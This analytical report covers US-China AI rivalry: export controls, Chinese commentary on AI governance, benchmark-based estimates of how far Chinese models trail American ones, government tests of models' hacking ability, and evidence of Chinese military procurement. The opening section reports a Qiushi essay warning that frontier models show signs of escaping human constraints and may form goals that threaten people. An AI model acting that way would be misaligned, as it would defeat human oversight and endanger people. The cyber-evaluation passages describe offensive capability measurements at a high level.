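On November 16, 2026, the day BIS issued its remote-access rule, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an unusually stark warning about AI. Qing (2026) writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on global AI governance, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people intended, and might even threaten human survival. This is close to what Amodei fears, and the essay makes it harder to argue that Beijing sees AI safety only as a Western excuse.

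Qing draws a very different conclusion about chips. The essay blames "certain countries", a common way of referring to the US, for repeated unilateral export controls, which Qing says keep lowering trust between the major powers and make it hard to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. Amodei hopes to keep the controls while negotiating on safety, but Qing's essay suggests that Beijing will present the controls as the obstacle to negotiating.

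The practical proposals are modest compared with the warning. Qing wants countries to begin with topics that are not politically sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. The essay calls for firm safety limits and for keeping AI under human control, but it doesn't propose a cap on training or outside inspection of Chinese developers. On November 27 the journal put a shorter version online, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which keeps the passage on human survival but leaves out the complaint about export controls, perhaps only because it reprints the part of the essay about risks.

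### Doubts about the race itself

Some critics, who care little about Nvidia's sales or Beijing's grievances, think the US is trying to win something that doesn't work like a race. The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their skepticism about AI hype. They expect AI to change economies over decades, because people and organizations take a long time to adopt new methods. They would rather invest in defenses against misuse than try to stop the technology from spreading. Anthropic answers that a government can deploy new software within weeks. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which don't require reorganizing a factory or retraining an army, but less plausible for most other uses.

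A related argument is that if Chinese developers stay a few months behind even with far less compute, further restrictions may gain very little time while reducing sales and worsening relations. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) writes that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. It shrank to months by early 2025, and seemed to shrink to weeks in July 2026, after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba. (The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.)

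This inference is reasonable but could be wrong. Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese developers would be without the restrictions, and they might have caught up entirely. A short lead can also be useful. A few months of early access to a model like Mythos is enough time to repair a lot of software, though not to rebuild a military or agree on global rules. So people who expect a gradual transition should care less about the lag than those who expect AI to start building its own successors soon.

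Skeptics also argue that slowing down Chinese developers slows the supply of cheap open-weight models to everyone else. Zhou says the leading Chinese models cost a fraction of what comparable closed American models do, in some cases less than a tenth. In the Xinhua report *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*, Zhang (2026) names DoorDash, Siemens and Airbnb among the Western companies that have turned to Chinese models, and says that since February, weekly use of Chinese models on the marketplace OpenRouter has overtaken that of American ones. But OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market, and the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic show that most paying customers go elsewhere. Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling chips to users of open models, adds that researchers need models they can take apart to make AI safer.

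The same openness helps people with bad intentions, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Qing concedes much of this in the *Qiushi* essay, citing criminals who used open-source tools to mass-produce false content and a flaw in a widely used open model that harmed companies in dozens of countries. This is a notable admission in a party journal, because open models are China's most successful AI export.

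The skeptics' last argument is that rivalry gets in the way of safety. Huang told Patel that conversations between American and Chinese AI researchers are "glaringly missing", and that the two sides should try to agree on what not to use AI for. *Governing AI before it governs us* (Jia and Wang, 2026) suggests starting with technical safety standards, which countries could share despite their political differences. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, takes Anthropic's warnings about AI seriously but objects to using them as a pretext for entrenching American developers or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. None of this requires much trust in the Chinese government, since two rivals can both want to avoid an accident. Shared tests would help both countries even if the chip restrictions stayed in place, so the argument supports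 talking to China more strongly than it supports selling it chips.

### The disputed facts

Values account for part of the disagreement. People differ on how much a commercial developer should suffer for its government's conduct, for example. But much of it comes down to five questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. **How far behind are the Chinese developers?** Anthropic said at least several months, while Chow's account suggested weeks. The answer changes with the test, and with whether one counts American models, like Mythos, that few customers can use.
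2. **What has the Chinese military done with these models?** Anthropic points to purchases of DeepSeek models for coordinating unmanned vehicles. A purchase shows interest, but it doesn't show that the system works or that a slightly better model would make it much more dangerous.
3. **How much compute do the developers really have?** Huang says that Huawei ships "millions" of chips. Feith cites an estimate that its 2026 output equals only 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300, a recent chip that does the work of several Huawei chips, against 6.9 million for the US. Neither figure includes the chips that Chinese developers smuggle in or rent abroad.
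4. **What have the rules done so far?** Feith sees a shortage that Chinese executives themselves admit. An essay in Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the restrictions were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect both effects, with less access to chips in the short term and a stronger push for domestic ones.
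5. **Do sales create dependence?** If they do, Chinese companies with good access to Nvidia chips should order fewer from Huawei and put less work into software for them. Epoch AI's finding that Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia, years after the first restrictions, suggests that the habit is hard to break. It says less about whether a Chinese government determined to break it could succeed.

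## How far Chinese models trail the American frontier

Most careful measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. This *capability lag* is the time between the release of a leading American model and the release of a Chinese model that scores as well. Estimates vary with the tests used and the rule for counting months.

The newest measurement, published on December 8, 2026, concerns hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks where a model has to exploit one weakness after another. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of July's Kimi K3, does about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October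 and published the weights in November, so the model trailed by about four months, or five for anyone who wanted to run it on their own machines.

Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These scores put the two models in the same class, but ten attempts are too few to say which is better, since a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Neither got through Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten. Moonshot has therefore caught up with the American frontier of June, but not with that of December.

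In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. The institute thinks this gap has "broadly held" since. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models will probably reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

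The US government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department, as BIS is. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then DeepSeek's flagship, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The testers compared it with American models on nine tests in five domains. These are the percentages that three of the models scored:

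| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 security puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private questions | 79 | 63 | 46 |
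| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |

CAISI needs one number for each model. It gets it with a version of *item response theory*, a method from psychological testing that estimates how able the students are and how hard the exam questions are at the same time. Here the models are the students. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

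p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model succeeds half the time on tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates both abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best reproduce the actual successes and failures in results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gives each of the five domains equal weight.

In this formula, the odds of success (the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing) equal e^(θ − δ). If one model is more able than another by a certain amount, its odds are better by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 gets 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 gets 999 and DeepSeek V4 gets 800, so GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4:

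460 ÷ 200 = 2.3

3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are thus about 12 times DeepSeek V4's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and DeepSeek V4's are 1 to 12.5, so DeepSeek V4 solves it about 7% of the time. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, DeepSeek V4 still succeeds 89% of the time. People with everyday questions may therefore hardly notice the gap, though it is very large on hard tasks.

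The gap between the percentages in the table looks smaller than a factor of 12. On the security puzzles, for example, scores of 71% and 32% correspond to odds of success that differ by a factor of only about five. Averaging across tasks shrinks the difference, because a test usually contains some tasks that both models solve and some that neither does.

To convert the gap from points into months, CAISI fits a straight line through American frontier models' scores by release date. The line reaches DeepSeek V4's level about eight months before DeepSeek V4 came out, which is roughly when OpenAI released GPT-5. If GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 are level, as CAISI says, then the American frontier gained 460 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about 54 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 is 28 points, or about half a month of progress at that rate. Choosing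 different tests could change the estimated lag far more than rerunning the same ones would.

### Why DeepSeek's own tests gave two months

DeepSeek's published results make V4 look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek and CAISI disagree mainly because they used different tests. On six of CAISI's nine tests, V4 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 4 percentage points. On the other three (the security puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), it trails by 33 to 39 points, and DeepSeek's report left all three out. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it did not choose those three because V4 did badly on them.

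This is probably partly because developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, and the test's questions and answers may also end up in the training text by accident. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and has not published it, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions. But the security puzzles are public and DeepSeek V4 does just as badly on them, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The mathematics tests also leave little room for a better model to score higher, since all three models in the table score above 90%.

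Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6's 60%. CAISI judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at its release. Overall, it was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

In October, the testing company Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index, a composite of tests of office work, coding, science and knowledge. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 points on the old version, fourth among 215 models (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it had passed GPT-6 Astra. Three days later, Artificial Analysis switched to a new version, in which tests with private questions or answers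 make up 60% of the score. On that version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 points, GPT-6 Astra 57 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one grew from 3 points to 12, though the models were the same.

This is good evidence that Chinese models do better on familiar tests, but not proof, because the company also removed questions that had become too easy and added two new tests. A 12-point gap also does not have to mean a long delay, since a wide gap can open in three months when the frontier moves quickly. On the company's separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

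### Different rules for counting months

Epoch AI compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models were seven months behind on average from then until the end of 2025. The longest lag was 14 months, ending in May 2024 when a Chinese model passed GPT-4, and the shortest was four months. By December 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, then eight months old.

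In a newer analysis, Epoch AI compares open-weight models with the frontier from January to late May 2026 and finds an average lag of four months. The leading open-weight models of that period, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, were Chinese, but the two analyses use different rules, so the lower figure doesn't show that China nearly halved its lag. For each day in the newer analysis, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. It counts the open-weight model as level if that model comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the benchmark data, which is a generous test. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months.

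The same data can also support a longer estimate of the lag. The open-weight models were 8 index points behind on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. CAISI found a similar lag for DeepSeek V4.

The rule alone can change the answer. Suppose the best American model scores 800 in August, a new American model scores 1,000 in February, and a Chinese model scores 900 in April.

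- No American model scored above 900 until February, so the Chinese model is two months behind.
- The newest American model that it has actually beaten is from August, so it is eight months behind.
- A straight line through the American scores passes 900 in November, so it is five months behind.

Epoch AI's rule works like the first calculation, which tends to give short lags, while CAISI uses a line. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 discusses all three in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the line because it does not systematically favor either side.

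These are the main estimates in months:

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model against best American, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model against best of any kind, January to May 2026 | 4 on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all domains | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all domains | 6 |
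| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 3 |
| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking | 4 to 5 |

### Gaps in percent

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March and called the gap "effectively closed", as China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses, and the American model was 39 points ahead. The formula for its expected share of the votes is:

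1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

A 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, a small but real advantage. The 2.7% figure means very little, because it is 39 points divided by a rating in the mid-1,400s, and the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6% even though no votes had changed. Arena also measures which answers people like, and people may like two answers equally well even if only one of the models could finish a day's programming work.

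The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence has found a smaller gap between Chinese and American models almost every time it has measured it. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports the firm's figures as 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily reports a further fall to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September. The trend is probably real, but percentage differences in test scores are hard to interpret near the top of the scale. A model that scores 90% instead of 93% is only about 3% worse by this measure, but it fails 10 tasks in 100 instead of 7.

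Some Chinese experts also see a gap. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that it had narrowed to two or three months; before DeepSeek's breakthrough, it was two or three years. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state telecom research institute, considers Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools. Yu's description fits the CAISI results well, since the security puzzles and PortBench both require a model to work through long tasks with tools.

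### Hacking ability

Hacking is the skill with the best evidence, because two governments test it and their results mostly agree. UK AISI's July study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In 2025, the institute had found lags of six to ten months. CAISI, using different tasks, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking.

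GLM-5.2 did worse on a long attack. "The Last Ones" is a range of about 20 computers, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. UK AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the knowledge for the next step or because it fails to follow a long plan.

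A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of the model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model gets a version of V8 that contains it and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the best American models averaged 76%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

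Kimi K3's 32% score on ExploitBench reflects partial credit for incomplete attacks. The benchmark gives credit for 16 stages, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 reached the last stage, which lets an attacker take over the target, for none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it for 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 earned credit for earlier stages but never reached the last.

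On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models had done so in six or seven of ten. That is enough to make Kimi K3 a danger to small, badly defended networks, at least when someone has already given it a way in.

The institutes called these results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They tested the American models with the outer safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the difference between what an ordinary attacker could get from Kimi K3 and from an American model was smaller than the difference in scores.

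In July, UK AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. The Kimi K3 test suggested that they had not yet done so. The December test suggests that Moonshot largely repeated those jumps within the following three months, but the two tests used different ranges, so their scores are not directly comparable.

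Chinese models are also much cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on a range cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, although extra attempts don't help much if the model always gets stuck at the same step. In the December test, each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

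### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI's estimate of eight months is one of the longest recent ones, and CAISI belongs to the department that also writes the chip controls. Outsiders cannot check PortBench because CAISI has not published it. CAISI has a good reason, since developers could train on a published test, and it has promised a detailed description. Two organizations outside the government, the ARC Prize Foundation (which wrote the ARC-AGI-2 questions) and the private company Artificial Analysis, have found much the same weakness in Chinese models.

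A more serious problem is that the result depends on a few tests. CAISI weights the five domains equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each in the DeepSeek study. Those two tests and PortBench made up about half the weight, and they are the three DeepSeek V4 did badly on. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 two months later, it left out ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 score within two points of each other on most of the tests the two studies share, although GLM-5.2 scores 7 points higher on the security puzzles. A model that is only slightly better and came out two months later should be about as far behind, or further. So at least part of the drop in the estimated lag, from eight months to six, probably comes from the change of tests.

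The test setup may also lower Chinese models' scores. CAISI runs every model in the same simple agent program and limits how much text each model can process. Developers get better results with software tuned for their own model, and a model that writes more as it reasons will reach the limit sooner. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, wrote 150 million tokens during Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with 87 million for the median model. The wording of a prompt also affects scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower until CAISI adopted a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

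CAISI responds that equal limits make the results comparable. It also used the developers' recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. This check is only partly reassuring, because GPQA is a multiple-choice test and DeepSeek V4 fell behind mostly on long tasks with tools. UK AISI says its own setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly.

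Another objection is that one number cannot describe a model that is strong in some areas and weak in others. In December 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93% to 92%, but solved only 40% of the tasks in a hacking test where GPT-5 solved 74%. CAISI's formula assumes that the better model is better by the same factor everywhere, which is clearly untrue here. CAISI says it chose the formula because it is simple and predicts results well. CAISI now fits a separate scale for hacking.

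The blogger scaling01 points out that a straight line hides sudden changes in the pace of progress, which could make Kimi K3 look further behind than it was. Scaling01 sees one clear change in the past five years, when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and perhaps another with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. CAISI's line for the GLM-5.2 study starts with o1, the first reasoning model, so it avoids the first change but still spans the possible second one.

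Together these problems could plausibly move CAISI's estimate by a couple of months, but they seem unlikely to shrink it to weeks, because DeepSeek V4 fell far behind on three quite different tests.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

These estimates measure the time between release dates, but American developers do not release all their models. CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4, for example, leaves out Mythos Preview because it covers only publicly released models. UK AISI notes that even Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. Epoch AI names unreleased models as one reason its estimate may be too short. If an American developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese developer releases at once, the real lag is three months longer than the measured one. Chinese developers may also hold models back, which would partly offset the error.

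Which lag matters most depends on the danger. The important date for criminal use of a capable hacking model is when its weights become public. If the concern is AI building better AI, the models that developers use internally matter most, and nobody outside the companies can measure how far the Chinese ones trail.

As in the earlier example of automated research, the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. At CAISI's rate of about 54 points a month, a developer eight months behind trails by some 430 points, so its models' odds of success on a given task are about 11 times worse. If the American frontier moved twice as fast and the developer stayed eight months behind, it would trail by about 860 points, and the odds would be over 100 times worse. But the lag in months still determines how long defenders have to prepare, and the models that anyone can download after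 that keep getting stronger.

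## Documented military, intelligence and security risks

The security case against Chinese AI models combines four claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others:

- China's armed forces use the models. There is good evidence that they are buying and testing them, but no public proof that they use them in live operations.
- The companies knowingly help the Chinese state. US officials say so but have published little proof.
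- The models expose foreign users to censorship, data collection or attack. Tests confirm some of this for some models, and much depends on how people run them.
- Open weights put dangerous abilities in anyone's hands. The evidence for this is the strongest, but it applies to open-weight models from any country.

### What the Chinese military has asked for

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), post many of their purchase requests online, and researchers have searched these for the names of AI models. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) counted dozens of documents from six months of 2025 that asked for tools based on DeepSeek models. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Reuters could not verify all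 the tenders that Cheung and Lau found, according to the Taipei Times (2025). In June 2025, a State Department official told Reuters of more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek, but that count included defense companies and other organizations linked to the PLA.

Dozens of requests for DeepSeek's models is a noticeable share when compared with the number of AI-related contract awards. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counts 2,857 such awards in 2023 and 2024, or about 700 every six months. DeepSeek appears in a far smaller share of all notices on the PLA's procurement site, perhaps one in 100,000. The site posts about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months, but most of them presumably have nothing to do with AI.

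The content of the requests is more informative than their number. The examples below come from two analyses. One is *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, who have read thousands of PLA documents for CSET. The other is a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China, as IANS describes it in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

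| Date | Models named | What the military wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | A model for an office network, to adapt locally | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek | A training range for hacking, with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Sixteen Nvidia H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modeling | McFaul and Bresnick |
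| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, flight path analysis, image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software and AI agents on a network without internet access | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |

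The House report also describes a hacking range in almost the same words as the March 2025 request. It dates the notice to July 10, but the request and the notice may belong to the same project. McFaul and Bresnick also found other requests to use DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack" and propaganda.

A tender proves that a military unit publicly sought something, but not that the unit received it, that it worked or that the developer knew. CSET treats the documents as a guide to priorities, and calls its main study of them *China's Military AI Wish List*. Public tenders also omit secret purchases, so they could understate military use as easily as overstate it. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

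A contract award is better evidence than a tender because it names a supplier. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computing equipment based on Huawei chips. A contractor like this can download DeepSeek's weights without paying or telling DeepSeek.

An official at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek for aeronautical research. Police forces are also trying DeepSeek in systems that analyze faces, vehicles and crowds on video, although Cheung and Lau say officers mostly use it to draft documents.

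Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful the models are. Some claim that DeepSeek's design cuts the energy needed for training by 40% compared with models like GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's energy use, so they can't have compared the two directly. Researchers at a PLA artillery academy, however, consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. They say the more compact V3 reasons less well and sometimes gives unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

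### From military use to military threat

McFaul and Bresnick argue that commercial developers build China's most capable models, so slowing those developers also slows the military. This is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on the task. A model from last year can translate documents or fill in medical records well enough, and the PLA would lose little if the next model came six months late. Controlling a swarm of drones depends on radio links, sensors and small onboard computers as well as the model. The argument is strongest for hacking, where newer models can carry out attacks that older ones could not.

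A common reply is that armies use American models too. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Chinese military also benefits from American models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defense systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Recorded Future judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA and China's defense industry have very likely adapted both foreign and domestic models for intelligence work. Even the "DeepSeek-70B" in the May 2025 request was probably a model that DeepSeek built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

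The PLA would therefore have language models even if every Chinese developer shut down. Open-weight models have an important advantage for the PLA over closed American ones because it can run them on its own isolated networks, as specified in the May 2026 request. If Chinese developers fell behind, the PLA would have to use weaker models on those networks.

### Do the companies help knowingly?

The state can use a company's published model without the company's cooperation, so the claim that Chinese developers knowingly help the state needs separate evidence. DeepSeek has faced the most accusations. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government had designated a Chinese military company. The committee called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct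 channel for foreign intelligence gathering", according to CyberScoop, but elsewhere in the report it wrote only that DeepSeek "can function" as an intelligence asset. Chinese agencies could probably obtain data sent by this route, but the route alone does not show that they have done so.

Two months later, the State Department official who had counted the procurement records told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations, beyond what anyone could get from its open models. The official also said that DeepSeek shared user information with China's surveillance apparatus. These accusations are much stronger, but the official was anonymous and published no evidence. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters then, or when the agency asked again about military use in October.

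In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba helped the Chinese military target the United States and gave it access to customer data. The newspaper could not verify the allegations, and Alibaba called them "complete nonsense".

The most specific recent allegation concerns Z.AI (Zhipu). The House committees reported in November 2026 that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees believe this bureau handles signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits show a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors may have bought software, asked for help with hacking or attended a sales presentation. A German article about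 Bloomberg's reporting (Seyfferth, 2026) adds that four Zhipu founders worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that Britain's MI5 considers close to Chinese intelligence. This past funding makes a relationship more plausible but does not show what the company does now.

BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, saying the company's research advances China's military modernization. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

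In September 2026, three US agencies said that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI had copied capabilities from American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". Beijing called such accusations unfounded, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). Even if the agencies are right, awareness would not show that the Chinese government ordered the copying.

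The US government may have better evidence that it has not made public. The House report, for example, has a classified annex. But the public case for knowing help consists mainly of official assertions and signs of contact.

### The Pentagon's list

The Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list after the section of the 2021 defense act that created it. Besides arms makers, the definition covers companies that contribute to China's defense industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes.

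On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added 65 entities (17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries) to its list of Chinese military companies, according to Holland & Knight (2026). They include Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Tencent has been on the list since 2025 and is trying to get off it, Fortune (2026) reports. Tencent called its listing a mistake and says it is neither a military company nor a military supplier. Alibaba also denies being a military company or taking part in military-civil fusion.

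A listing has few immediate legal effects beyond barring a company from US defense contracts, which Alibaba and Tencent hardly depend on. But it deters some business partners. American defense contractors, for instance, now have to check their suppliers and lobbying firms for links to listed companies.

The list is weak evidence of what any one company has done. NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* describes the inclusion of well-known private companies as a sign of growing wariness about Beijing's overall strategy. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) notes that the Pentagon removed 10 entities because they do not operate in the United States, a reason unrelated to military ties. Politics may also affect the list. A version that appeared briefly in February named Alibaba and Baidu but left out two Chinese memory chipmakers. The June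 version restored the chipmakers. Presidents Trump and Xi had planned to meet in Beijing between the two releases, so diplomacy may have influenced the timing.

### What Chinese law can compel

Chinese companies have little power to refuse the state. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work and to keep its secrets, and Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. The Data Security Law of 2021 obliges companies to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. Rules from 2023 require AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to generate content calling for the overthrow of the state.

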